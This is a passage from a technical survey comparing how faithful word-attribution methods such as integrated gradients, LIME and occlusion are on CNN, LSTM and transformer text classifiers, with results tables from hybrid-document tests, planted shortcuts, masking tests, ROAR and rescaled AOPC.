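| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Occlusion | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
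| LRP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

LIMSSE is a version of LIME that runs the network on stretches of the text up to six words long, instead of on copies of the text with scattered words missing.

The newsgroups results are more informative than the Yelp results. Yelp has only two labels, so most of the sentences in a hybrid review usually come from the predicted class, and a random word scores a hit about two-thirds of the time. On the newsgroups, the L2 gradient is barely better than chance for the LSTM but reaches 0.79 for the CNN. Gradient times input also does much better for the CNN than for the LSTM.

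LRP, DeepLIFT and LIMSSE reduced the gap to between 0.06 and 0.11. The LSTM must therefore have used the right sentences in most of the documents where gradient times input pointed to others. Integrated gradients did not help, although Poerner and colleagues had expected it to correct for parts of the LSTM where the output is flat. They suggest 50 steps may have been too few.

On the CNN, LRP and gradient times input have the same scores to two decimals, as expected, since the two methods are nearly equivalent on a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLU and max-pooling. For Yelp, occlusion on the CNN does worse than choosing a word at random, probably because hybrid reviews contain several phrases that express the same sentiment, so when occlusion removes one, max-pooling selects another.

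On the CNN for Yelp, using probabilities instead of logits raised the score of gradient times input from 0.86 to 0.95, the opposite of the effect on BERT. Poerner and colleagues' explanation is that, with two classes, the network can store evidence for one label as evidence against the other, which the logit for a single label misses. Bastings and colleagues' models had only one output number, so this problem could not arise.

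Hybrid documents provide a less certain ground truth than planted tokens, because a positive review can contain a negative sentence and many sentences contain no evidence at all. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise caution about the absolute scores but consider comparisons valid. That is reasonable when comparing methods on one network, but comparisons between networks still require some caution, because the LSTM and the CNN can assign different topics to the same hybrid document. Poerner and colleagues also discarded the 14% to 20% of newsgroup hybrids whose predicted topic matched none of the sentences, and the discarded documents may differ between the networks.

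### Textual mosaics on DistilBERT

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to transformers. It joins two or four texts, half of them from a target class, into a "textual mosaic". To make the expected answer more reliable, it uses only texts that the model classifies correctly when given each one separately.

A hit in the hybrid-document test depends on one word, but the TextFocus score uses every word. Positive scores belong in the texts of the target class and negative scores in the others. After adjusting for the length of each text, TextFocus is

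(size of the scores in the right place) / (size of all scores).

For example, suppose the positive and negative scores average 0.6 and −0.1 in the target text, and 0.2 and −0.5 in the other text. TextFocus is then (0.6 + 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.79. Random scores give about 0.5.

Mariotti and colleagues tested three DistilBERT classifiers:

| Method | SST | IMDb | Emotions in tweets |
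|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (unknown-word baseline) | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

The gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP all scored about 0.5. The average for integrated gradients on SST also fell to 0.51 when Mariotti and colleagues used a network with random weights.

The results for gradient times input and LIME match those on planted tokens in BERT. The gradient result is consistent with the success of the L2 norm, because Mariotti and colleagues used the mean, which also did poorly on BERT. The L2 norm is badly suited to TextFocus anyway, since half of a perfect answer consists of negative scores and an L2 norm cannot be negative.

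DeepLIFT may be another method that works on an LSTM but not on a transformer. It scored 0.78 on the newsgroups LSTM, where chance was 0.22, but did no better than chance on DistilBERT. The comparison is indirect because the results come from two studies that used different tests and implementations. DeepLIFT also has known software problems on transformers.

Integrated gradients looks better here than in the shortcut experiment, where its precision on BERT was 0.71 for single tokens on SST with the mask baseline, but the numbers are not comparable. A high TextFocus score requires most of the scores to be in the right texts, while precision requires one particular token to rank first. Mariotti and colleagues also increased the number of steps until the scores summed to within 1% of the change in output. A zero baseline on BERT would probably fail this check.

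TextFocus has no results for a CNN or an LSTM, so it cannot yet compare architectures. Running it on the classifiers from the hybrid-document experiment would mainly require replacing the marker that separates the texts.

### Easy shortcuts and harder ones

A method that finds one planted shortcut may miss another. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single-token shortcut every time in all three datasets, but its precision for the token-in-context shortcut was 0.76 on SST, 0.68 on the toxic comments and 0.35 on IMDb, where the texts are about ten times as long as in SST. Even the L2 gradient on BERT had its lowest score, 0.87, for the token-in-context shortcut on IMDb.

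The ranking of methods can also change with the task. In another experiment, Poerner and colleagues had networks predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural, and counted a hit if the highest-scored word was the verb's subject. On an LSTM, LRP scored 0.86. LIMSSE, which had been the best method on the LSTM for newsgroups, scored only 0.67, hardly better than the 0.66 from always choosing the last word before the verb. LIMSSE's samples of up to six words are long enough to indicate a topic but often too short to connect a verb with a distant subject.

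Planted tokens are also unusually strong evidence of the label. They never occur in the original texts, always determine the label, and appear in a large share of the training data. Their vectors get no pretraining, so they may differ in scale from those of ordinary words, which could affect gradients. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, call the earlier planted shortcuts extreme cases and use actors' names in film reviews instead. They trained GPT-2, a transformer that reads text from left to right, on data in which one name always accompanied positive reviews and another negative ones.

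These names strongly affected the model's predictions even when only 0.3% of the training reviews contained them. When Eshuijs and colleagues inserted the "negative" actor into positive reviews, accuracy on those reviews fell from 84% to 54%. Inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained the names, the model relied on them almost entirely. When each name appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and matched its usual label 80% of the time, the misleading name still lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

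A model trained on such a weak shortcut uses the name together with the rest of the review, so a faithful attribution need not rank the name first. An LSTM and BERT might also depend on the name to different degrees, and precision would then reflect both the quality of the method and the strength of that dependence. To separate the two, a researcher could replace the name with a neutral one, measure how much each network's output changes, and check whether the name's attribution score is higher in the texts where the change is larger.

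## Does the masking test behave the same way on every model?

Researchers can use planted tokens to test whether an explanation method works, but only on models they train for the purpose. For ordinary classifiers, they mostly use the masking test, and some use it to compare architectures as well as methods. A masking score depends both on how well the attribution ranks the words and on how the model responds to a text with words missing, which is unrelated to the explanation.

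### Counting words until the label changes

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) compared five networks, each with an attention layer on top: BERT, an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), a CNN, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each word separately. The tasks were classifying sentiment on SST and IMDb, classifying news by topic, detecting bad reactions to drugs in tweets, and detecting anaemia from hospital records.

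They removed words from each text, most important first, until the predicted label changed. The score is the share of words removed by then, so lower is better. Their main ranking was scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. They also tried gradient times input, integrated gradients and word omission, a form of occlusion that deletes the word. For those three, the table averages their published results over the five datasets and two types of attention layer:

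| Ranking | BERT | LSTM | GRU | CNN | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Gradient times input | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Word omission | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

With scaled attention, BERT needs about twice the share of words masked as the CNN does. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that attention is a better guide when a network mixes less context into each word's vector. In a later thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, Chrysostomou claims more broadly that models with many parameters give less faithful explanations. The thesis cites the benchmark of Atanasova and colleagues, whose averages give that claim only mixed support.

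Parameter count does not explain the table well. Based on the settings in the thesis, the CNN has about 154,000 weights and the GRU about 140,000, excluding the word vectors and the layers on top. Yet the smaller GRU needs a larger share of words under three of the four rankings.

The gap between BERT and the CNN also disappears under word omission, at 0.44 and 0.43. Word omission is the best of the four rankings on BERT and the worst on the CNN. Since it makes the same BERT models change their labels sooner than the gradient-based rankings do, those rankings must have been poor ones for BERT, at least by this test. This conclusion holds even if 0.5 on BERT and 0.5 on a CNN mean different things, because it only compares rankings on BERT.

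The result depends more on the task than on the network. With scaled attention, the share of words that had to be removed to change the label, averaged over all five networks, was 0.10 for the hospital records and 0.77 for the drug tweets. Deleting words from a tweet that reports no drug reaction will rarely produce one that does, so many of those tweets probably kept their label until few or no words were left.

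Chrysostomou and Aletras also changed the networks, multiplying each word's contribution by a learned number that depends on the word but not its context. With the simplest version, the share of words that had to be masked to change the label under scaled attention fell from 0.44 to 0.20 on the LSTM, from 0.27 to 0.16 on the CNN and from 0.52 to 0.29 on BERT, while F1 stayed about the same. They interpret this as a gain in faithfulness, but the other three rankings also required masking fewer words on the modified networks in most cases. Some of the gain may therefore come from the modified networks changing their labels more easily, rather than from better attention weights.

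### Equal accuracy, unequal fidelity

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, argue that the masking test should not be used to compare models. They used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks: SST, toxic comments on Wikipedia, toxic comments on news sites (Civil Comments), and tweets about climate change. They ranked the words by integrated gradients and replaced them one at a time with the unknown-word token until the label changed.

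Their fidelity score is one minus the average share of words replaced, so higher is better. A text whose label never changes counts as fully replaced and scores zero.

| Dataset | F1: BERT | F1: RoBERTa | Fidelity: BERT | Fidelity: RoBERTa | Label never changes: BERT | Label never changes: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0% | 86.0% |
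| Civil Comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Climate tweets | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5% | 14.0% |

BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate on the Wikipedia comments, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high. This is because RoBERTa keeps its label until the end of the masking test on 86% of the comments (see the last two columns), and each of those comments scores zero regardless of how good its attribution is.

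Leaving those comments out reverses the order. RoBERTa's fidelity of 0.118 comes from the 14% of comments that do change label, so their average score is 0.118/0.14, or 0.84. That means RoBERTa changed label after losing about 16% of the words. The same calculation for BERT gives 0.304/0.91, or 0.33, so BERT needed about 67%. (The two groups contain different comments, so this is no fairer a comparison than the original one.)

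The label each model gives a fully masked text could produce this pattern. About 91% of the comments are not toxic. If BERT labels a text of only unknown-word tokens as toxic, every comment it first labelled harmless must change label by the last step. If RoBERTa labels the same text as harmless, the comments it first labelled harmless need not change. Crothers and colleagues do not report the labels for fully masked texts, but the 9% and 86% fit this explanation closely.

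The attributions may have contributed too. They came from integrated gradients with a zero vector as the baseline input, which worked badly on BERT in the experiment with planted shortcuts. If the words had been masked in a better order, the predicted label of some texts might have changed partway through the masking.

### A good ranking with the worst possible score

Crothers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a phrase from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". Integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. The table shows the probability of "positive" as they masked or deleted the words in order:

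| Words removed so far | Masked | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| "beautiful" | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| + "images" | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| + "solemn" | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| + "The" | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| + "and" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The probability of the positive label is lowest after the third word is masked, so the attribution seems to have picked out the right words. The probability then rises again, to almost 95% when only the word "words" is left. Because the predicted label never changes, the phrase gets the worst possible score.

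The rebound also lowers AOPC, the average drop in probability over the five masking steps, which is 9.8 percentage points here. With the same word ranking, it would have been 17.3 points if the probability had stayed at 71.7% after the third word was masked.

A simple model shows that even a perfect explanation can get any score. Suppose a classifier gives "funny" 3 points, "warm" 2, "surprisingly" 1 and "and" 0, and answers "positive" if the total is above a threshold. For the review "surprisingly warm and funny", the correct attribution is 3, 2, 1 and 0 whatever the threshold. The test hides "funny" first, then "warm", then "surprisingly":

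| Threshold | Words hidden when the label changes | Share of words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| −1 | Never | 1 |

The three classifiers use the same words in the same way, and the same explanation is correct for all of them. They differ only in how much evidence a prediction requires or, for the classifier with the lowest threshold, in the output for an empty text.

Resistance to missing words can also be desirable, because removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. Crothers and colleagues compare the masking test to an adversarial attack, a small change to a text that makes the classifier err without changing the text's true label. In a news story about a recall vote in Venezuela, either replacing "vote" with "election" or masking it changed BERT's label from world news to business news. A classifier that resisted both changes would be more reliable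 but would have lower fidelity.

Earlier work had suggested that training on such attacks makes models more interpretable, because their masking scores rise. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 more classifiers, each on an even mix of ordinary texts and texts from one of four attacks. BERT's fidelity on ordinary Civil Comments rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack. On SST it hardly changed, ranging from 45.4 to 49.9. On Civil Comments, the differences between these BERT models are many times larger than the original gap of about five points between BERT and RoBERTa.

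Crothers and colleagues therefore propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking". They still think the test is meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model.

### Texts unlike anything in training

The order in which words are masked cannot explain why a model becomes more confident as a text loses its content. According to the out-of-distribution objection, masked texts are unlike the training data, so the model has never learned how to respond to them.

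Crothers and colleagues looked for evidence inside the networks by averaging the vectors from the second-last layer into one vector per text and comparing masked texts with real ones. As they masked more words, the average vector moved further from that of the real texts, and the masked texts became more alike. On SST, where their texts averaged about 12 tokens, masking two tokens moved many of them well away from the real data. The Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens and moved less with each masked token, but changing their labels took far more masking. RoBERTa's vectors moved less than BERT's on those comments, which may be why its labels were so stable.

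This evidence is indirect. Removing a text's content should change its vector, and a network could in principle still make a sensible prediction from the new vector. The change shows that masked texts are unfamiliar, but it doesn't establish that the predictions for them are arbitrary.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but predictions on unfamiliar inputs also depend on the random seed and the model's initial tendencies. The more usual complaint, which they trace to work on images by Hooker and colleagues, is that a drop in performance might come from either the lost information or the unfamiliar input. They reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because changing the words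 changed the prediction.

Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word in an input leaves just the mask token, which never appeared in that training. Suppose two models trained with different seeds both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but give the mask token 0.9 and 0.2. Occlusion then scores "superb" at 0.05 on one model and 0.75 on the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

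Masking words in a different way may reduce the problem. Hase and colleagues compared deleting the word, replacing it with a zero vector or the mask token, averaging the prediction over possible substitutes, and blocking attention to the word. Some of these methods made the inputs less unfamiliar than others, but changing how they trained the model helped much more. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to hide words without shifting the positions of the others. A comparison that includes an ordinary CNN cannot use this method, because an ordinary CNN has no attention.

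### How often the metrics prefer a real explanation

If models responded entirely arbitrarily to masked texts, masking scores could not be used to distinguish real attributions from random numbers. Chan and colleagues (2022) tested this on BERT and on a CNN of Kim's design in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. Nobody knows which of two real attributions is more faithful, so they paired attributions from LIME, word omission, gradients and integrated gradients with random word scores. They estimated diagnosticity as the share of pairs in which the metric rated the real attribution higher.

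They used 8,000 pairs for each classifier on each of three datasets: SST, IMDb and news stories. The averages over the datasets were:

| Metric | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

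Correlation and monotonicity measure how closely the word scores follow the model's probability as the test removes or adds words. The values in the last row are so low because removing one word rarely changes the label, which leaves most pairs tied.

Comprehensiveness has the best average on both classifiers, and its results are not consistently better on either one. On SST, the real attribution gets the better comprehensiveness score in 75.4% of pairs on BERT and 71.4% on the CNN. On the news stories, it does so in 74.2% on BERT and 81.7% on the CNN. Metrics based on a change of label are less reliable than comprehensiveness and sufficiency on both classifiers. Chan and colleagues' explanation, which the Wikipedia comments also suggest, is that a label is less likely to change if the model would also give it to an empty text.

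The metrics can also give conflicting rankings. For one sentence praising a police film, LIME's attribution ranked first of the four attributions by the share of words removed but last by sufficiency, and the reverse was true for word omission.

Diagnosticity assumes that real attributions are better than random ones. If a method fails on BERT, a perfect metric would not prefer its attributions, and diagnosticity would wrongly count that against the metric. More importantly, each pair of real and random attributions explains a single prediction by one classifier. Comprehensiveness could rank explanations equally well on BERT and on the CNN even if its typical values were twice as high on one of them. The results support using comprehensiveness to compare explanations within a model, but they don't show whether its values can be compared between models.

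Even within one model, an average over thousands of pairs can hide failures. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which plain fidelity scored completely random explanations higher than ones that matched the known answer.

### Retraining after each round of masking

Retraining the model on masked texts is one way to make them familiar to it. Hooker and colleagues introduced this method for images as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text and applied it to an LSTM with attention and to RoBERTa.

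In ROAR, a researcher masks the 10% of words with the highest attribution scores in every text, trains a new model on the result, and records its performance. They then repeat this with the top 20%, 30% and so on. If the attribution is good, masking these words should lower performance faster than masking random words does.

Redundant evidence can make a faithful attribution look wrong on this test. Madsen, Meade and colleagues give the example of a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the first model relied only on "great", a faithful attribution ranks "liked" low. But a model retrained without "great" can use "liked" and stay accurate. Their version of the test, Recursive ROAR, therefore recomputes the attribution on each new model before masking more words. In the next round, "liked" should rank highest and be masked too.

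They summarise the result as a percentage, RACU:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the attribution's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance at full masking).

For example, if F1 averages 0.75 under random masking and 0.65 when masking follows the attribution's order, and full masking gives 0.5, RACU is 0.10/0.25, or 40%. A RACU of zero means the attribution's order is no better than a random one. Each architecture has its own random curve and lower limit, so a high starting F1 does not by itself raise or lower a model's score.

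| Dataset | Gradient: LSTM | Gradient: RoBERTa | Gradient times input: LSTM | Gradient times input: RoBERTa | Integrated gradients: LSTM | Integrated gradients: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 7.6 | 26.1 | 28.0 | 18.6 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| IMDb | 3.1 | 25.4 | 28.4 | 16.9 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | 50.7 | −10.7 | 41.0 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes records | 57.4 | 57.9 | 33.7 | 53.4 | 11.4 | 26.1 |
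| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 34.0 | 53.9 | 22.4 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

The last row is an artificial question-answering task. The most striking result is on the SNLI sentence pairs, where integrated gradients is the best method on RoBERTa but worse than random on the LSTM. That gap is far larger than the uncertainty over five seeds. On SST and IMDb, the gradient does better on RoBERTa and gradient times input does better on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues found the same reversal with planted shortcuts in BERT. This reversal does not hold for every task, since gradient times input also does much better on RoBERTa than on the LSTM for SNLI and the diabetes records.

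Madsen, Meade and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. Their evidence is stronger than a comparison of ordinary masking scores, because the networks were trained on masked texts and each score has its own random baseline. But the test measures an architecture together with its training procedure, not the particular model someone wants to explain, because each point on the curve comes from a new model that may rely on different words.

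Retraining can also leak the label. If the test masks "bad" in negative reviews because it is evidence for "negative", the remaining uses of "bad" are in positive reviews, and a new model can learn to treat the word as a sign of praise. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were already masked. Leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful. An architecture better at using such clues would therefore get lower faithfulness scores, which would bias a comparison between an LSTM and RoBERTa.

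The test also takes a lot of computation. With nine masking levels and five seeds, testing one method on one dataset requires training 45 new networks for each architecture.

### Training one model to handle missing words

The alternative is to include masked texts in the original training, so that the test can be run on the same model that is in use. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each text in a training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and the models became much less sensitive to missing words.

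Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this to every level of masking. They left half of each batch unmasked and masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each text in the other half. They trained two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on unmasked texts, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data.

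Their results also support the out-of-distribution objection more directly than the movement of vectors does. When they masked every token, ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than a rule that always picks the most common label. A model that had learned which label to predict for a fully masked text would at least match that rule, and the models with masked training did. In a statistical test on the networks' internal activations, texts masked in the order given by an attribution method consistently resembled the training data only after masked training.

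They then ran the recursive test without retraining. The scores below are for signed and absolute rankings on SST. Each score is the area between the random curve and the attribution's curve, in percentage points.

| Method | Signed | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |

Signed rankings have an advantage because masking by them removes only the evidence for the label and keeps the evidence against it, which can push the model to the opposite answer. The exception is gradient times input, which does worse than random with its signs but better than random when they are ignored. This fits its results on planted tokens in BERT, where it often seemed to give important words the wrong sign.

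Occlusion was consistently among the best methods, although it did poorly on BERT in the benchmark by Atanasova and colleagues. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar attribute its success to the training, which masks words as occlusion does. But the test also masks words, which gives occlusion an advantage on any model. They did not measure faithfulness on ordinary RoBERTa models because they consider the test invalid there. Gradients and integrated gradients scored higher than under Recursive ROAR, with RACU values of 40.4 and 45.3 on SST compared with 26.1 and 32.9, but leakage may have lowered the older figures.

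Masked training would not make a classifier change its label on a harmless Wikipedia comment, and it shouldn't. But BERT and RoBERTa would probably both learn to label a blank text harmless, because that is the most common label. One of them could then no longer look twice as faithful as the other just because their arbitrary defaults differed. Models could still differ in how much redundant evidence they use, and so in the highest and lowest AOPC that any attribution could reach.

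No published study appears to have trained a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on masked texts in the same way and then compared their scores. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar rely on RoBERTa's pretraining with mask tokens and on its large capacity. Recursive ROAR shows that an LSTM can learn from masked texts, but it trains its networks on one masking level at a time. A small CNN might lose accuracy if it were trained on every level at once.

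Zheng and colleagues limit how much of the input is masked, instead of training the model to handle any amount of masking. They fine-tune a copy of the model on texts with a small random share of the input missing, and never remove more than that share during the test. If the limit is 10% and an attribution marks 40 words in a 100-word text as important, the test removes a random 10 of the 40 and averages the results over many such draws. The same copy is used for all explanation methods, and its training masks cannot leak the label because they are random. In experiments on images, time series and text, they degraded good explanations by known amounts, and their test ranked the explanations by quality more accurately than earlier metrics did. However, the test measures how the fine-tuned copy responds, which may differ from how the original model responds.

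### Metrics and toolkits from 2025 and 2026

In its definition of faithfulness, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an attribution to predict what happens when someone makes a valid change to the input. Masking is valid only if the model's training data included masked texts. By that standard, most masking scores in comparisons of CNNs, LSTMs and BERT are invalid.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit, tries to make the masking gentler by replacing ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency with "soft" versions. Instead of removing a whole word, these drop random parts of its vector, with the amount depending on the word's score. This may disrupt a network less, especially if it was trained with dropout. But the toolkit supports only transformers, and its example ranks methods on a single model, so it doesn't show whether soft scores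 are comparable between architectures. DeepLIFT ranked first for faithfulness in that example, though it had done no better than chance on DistilBERT in the tests with textual mosaics.

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) compared models without a masking test in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*. They scored six explanation methods on five transformers, from TinyBERT to the much larger DeBERTa-xlarge, using measures that include agreement with human markings and stability when the text changes slightly. LIME scored 0.97 for human agreement on the largest model, and attention was the most stable method, but neither result is evidence of faithfulness.

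Sarpong and Commey also list completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, as a measure of faithfulness. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness on any network if it uses enough steps, so completeness cannot be used to tell whether the method works better on one architecture than on another.

Researchers still use ordinary masking tests to compare models. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) applies them to BERT classifiers that detect dementia from transcripts of speech. The study compares a version that predicts through BERT's mask token with one that uses a standard classification layer, keeping the data, pretrained network and seeds the same. This removes most of the differences that complicate a comparison between a CNN and BERT. But only the first version has the mask token in its inputs throughout training, so if the test hides words with that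 token, the masked transcripts will be more similar to that version's training inputs than to the other's.

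## Rescaling masking scores so that models can be compared

The best masking score any explanation can reach usually differs between two models, even if both have learned to handle missing words equally well. Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the highest and lowest possible scores for each model and text, then calculating where an attribution's score falls between them. They demonstrate the problem on models small enough to work out by hand.

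### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Two of the models take four words as input, each either present (1) or hidden (0), and output the sum of fixed weights for the words that are present. Model A has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and model B has 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so both output 1 for the complete text. Because each output is a sum, the weights are the correct attributions.

With these attributions, comprehensiveness comes to 0.75 for A and 0.90 for B:

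| Words hidden | Model A: drop | Model B: drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfect, but B's scores higher because B depends mostly on one word, so its output drops sharply almost at once. B also has the better sufficiency score, at 0.35 against 0.50 (lower is better). Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few words may be a good property in a model, but want researchers to measure it separately.

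A flawed explanation of B can even score higher than the perfect explanation of A. If an attribution swaps B's two most important words, the drops become 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. They average 0.775, still above A's 0.75.

### How interactions between words move the range

The other two models treat the four words as two pairs, worth 0.7 and 0.3 points. The OR model adds a pair's points if at least one of its words is present, and the AND model adds them only if both are. Neither model has weights that could serve as the correct attribution, so Edin and colleagues tried every order of hiding the words.

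On the OR model, hiding both words of the more valuable pair first gives the highest AOPC. The drops are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, an average of 0.6. On the AND model, hiding one word from each pair brings the output to zero, so the best order gives drops of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.925.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.90 |
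| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst masking order on the AND model scores higher than the best order on the OR model, so raw scores cannot show which model has the better explanation.

Real networks have such interactions too. Edin, Christensen and colleagues describe one, which they call self-repair, in the attention layers of large language models (*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, 2025). Suppose two positions carry the same information and each gets half of the attention. Removing one changes nothing, because the softmax shifts its share of attention to the other. The output changes only if both are removed. They found such OR-like cases in every input they examined, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

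### The rescaled score

The correction of Edin and colleagues is

rescaled score = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC).

The equation printed in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, evidently by mistake, since the paper's algorithm uses the version above. The perfect attribution for A now scores (0.75 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.50) = 1, and the one for B scores (0.90 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35) = 1. The flawed attribution for B scores (0.775 − 0.35)/0.55, or about 0.77, so it no longer scores higher than the perfect one for A. The same formula works for sufficiency, where 0 is the best score.

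In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) had already proposed a correction that takes less computation. They tested words that people had marked as evidence on logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM and RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate model on all six datasets, but on five of them the marked words had worse sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. Carton and colleagues therefore warn against comparing raw scores across models. They divide comprehensiveness by the drop in probability from removing the entire text, and adjust sufficiency in a similar way.

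Rescaling helps when a model has a strong default answer. In a set of Wikipedia comments, people had marked few or no words in the comments without personal attacks. These nearly empty explanations still scored as highly sufficient, because RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. After rescaling, their sufficiency was much lower.

The correction would leave the scores of models A and B at 0.75 and 0.90. Both outputs fall from 1 to 0 when all the words are removed, so it divides both scores by 1. Dividing by the model's original output, as Edin and colleagues do in their work on self-repair, has the same limitation. Only the range over different orders accounts for how the evidence is spread over the words.

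### Searching for the limits

For short texts, one can try every order of masking the words. A 12-word text has about 479 million orders, but these involve only 4,096 different masked texts, so a program that stores the model's outputs needs to run the model only 4,096 times. A 50-word text has more than a quadrillion masked versions, too many for an exact search.

Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which they took from Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). To find the upper limit, the program hides each word on its own and keeps the B words with the largest drops. It then extends each of these with each remaining word in turn, adds the new drop to the running total, and keeps the B partial orders with the largest totals. It continues until all the words are hidden. To find the lower limit, it repeats the search but keeps the smallest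 totals.

For a text of N words, the search takes about B × N² runs of the model, compared with N for an ordinary masking test. With B = 5, a 100-word text needs 50,000 runs, which took BERT about one minute on an A100 graphics processor. A text of 512 tokens needs 1.3 million runs and took about ten minutes, so a thousand such texts would take about a week. But the limits do not depend on the attribution, so the same search can be used for every explanation method tested on that model and dataset.

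Edin and colleagues choose the beam size B by starting at 1 and doubling it until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. A beam of 5 was enough on most datasets, and on short texts it gave nearly the same results as the exact search. AG-News, a collection of news stories, needed a beam of 1,000. With that beam, a typical 37-word story takes about as many runs as a 512-token text does with a beam of 5.

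They suspect that AG-News models contain words that matter only in combination. The OR model shows how this could mislead a narrow search. Hiding any single word has no effect, so a beam of one picks its first word arbitrarily. If that word is from the less valuable pair, the only immediate gain comes from hiding the other word in the pair, and the search ends with an AOPC of 0.4 instead of 0.6. An upper limit that is too low makes attributions look better than they are, and this error is likely to be largest on models with strong interactions between words.

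The search could also be exploiting the model's odd reactions to masked texts, which would make the upper limit meaningless as a standard for explanations. Zhou and Shah tested this on a RoBERTa classifier for SST, using the searched order itself as an explanation. It reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for a random order. They found no strong evidence that the search was exploiting the model, and its explanations also did well on tests with known answers. LIME came close to the searched value without optimising for it, which suggests that the limit was realistic for this model.

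### Twelve transformers on five datasets

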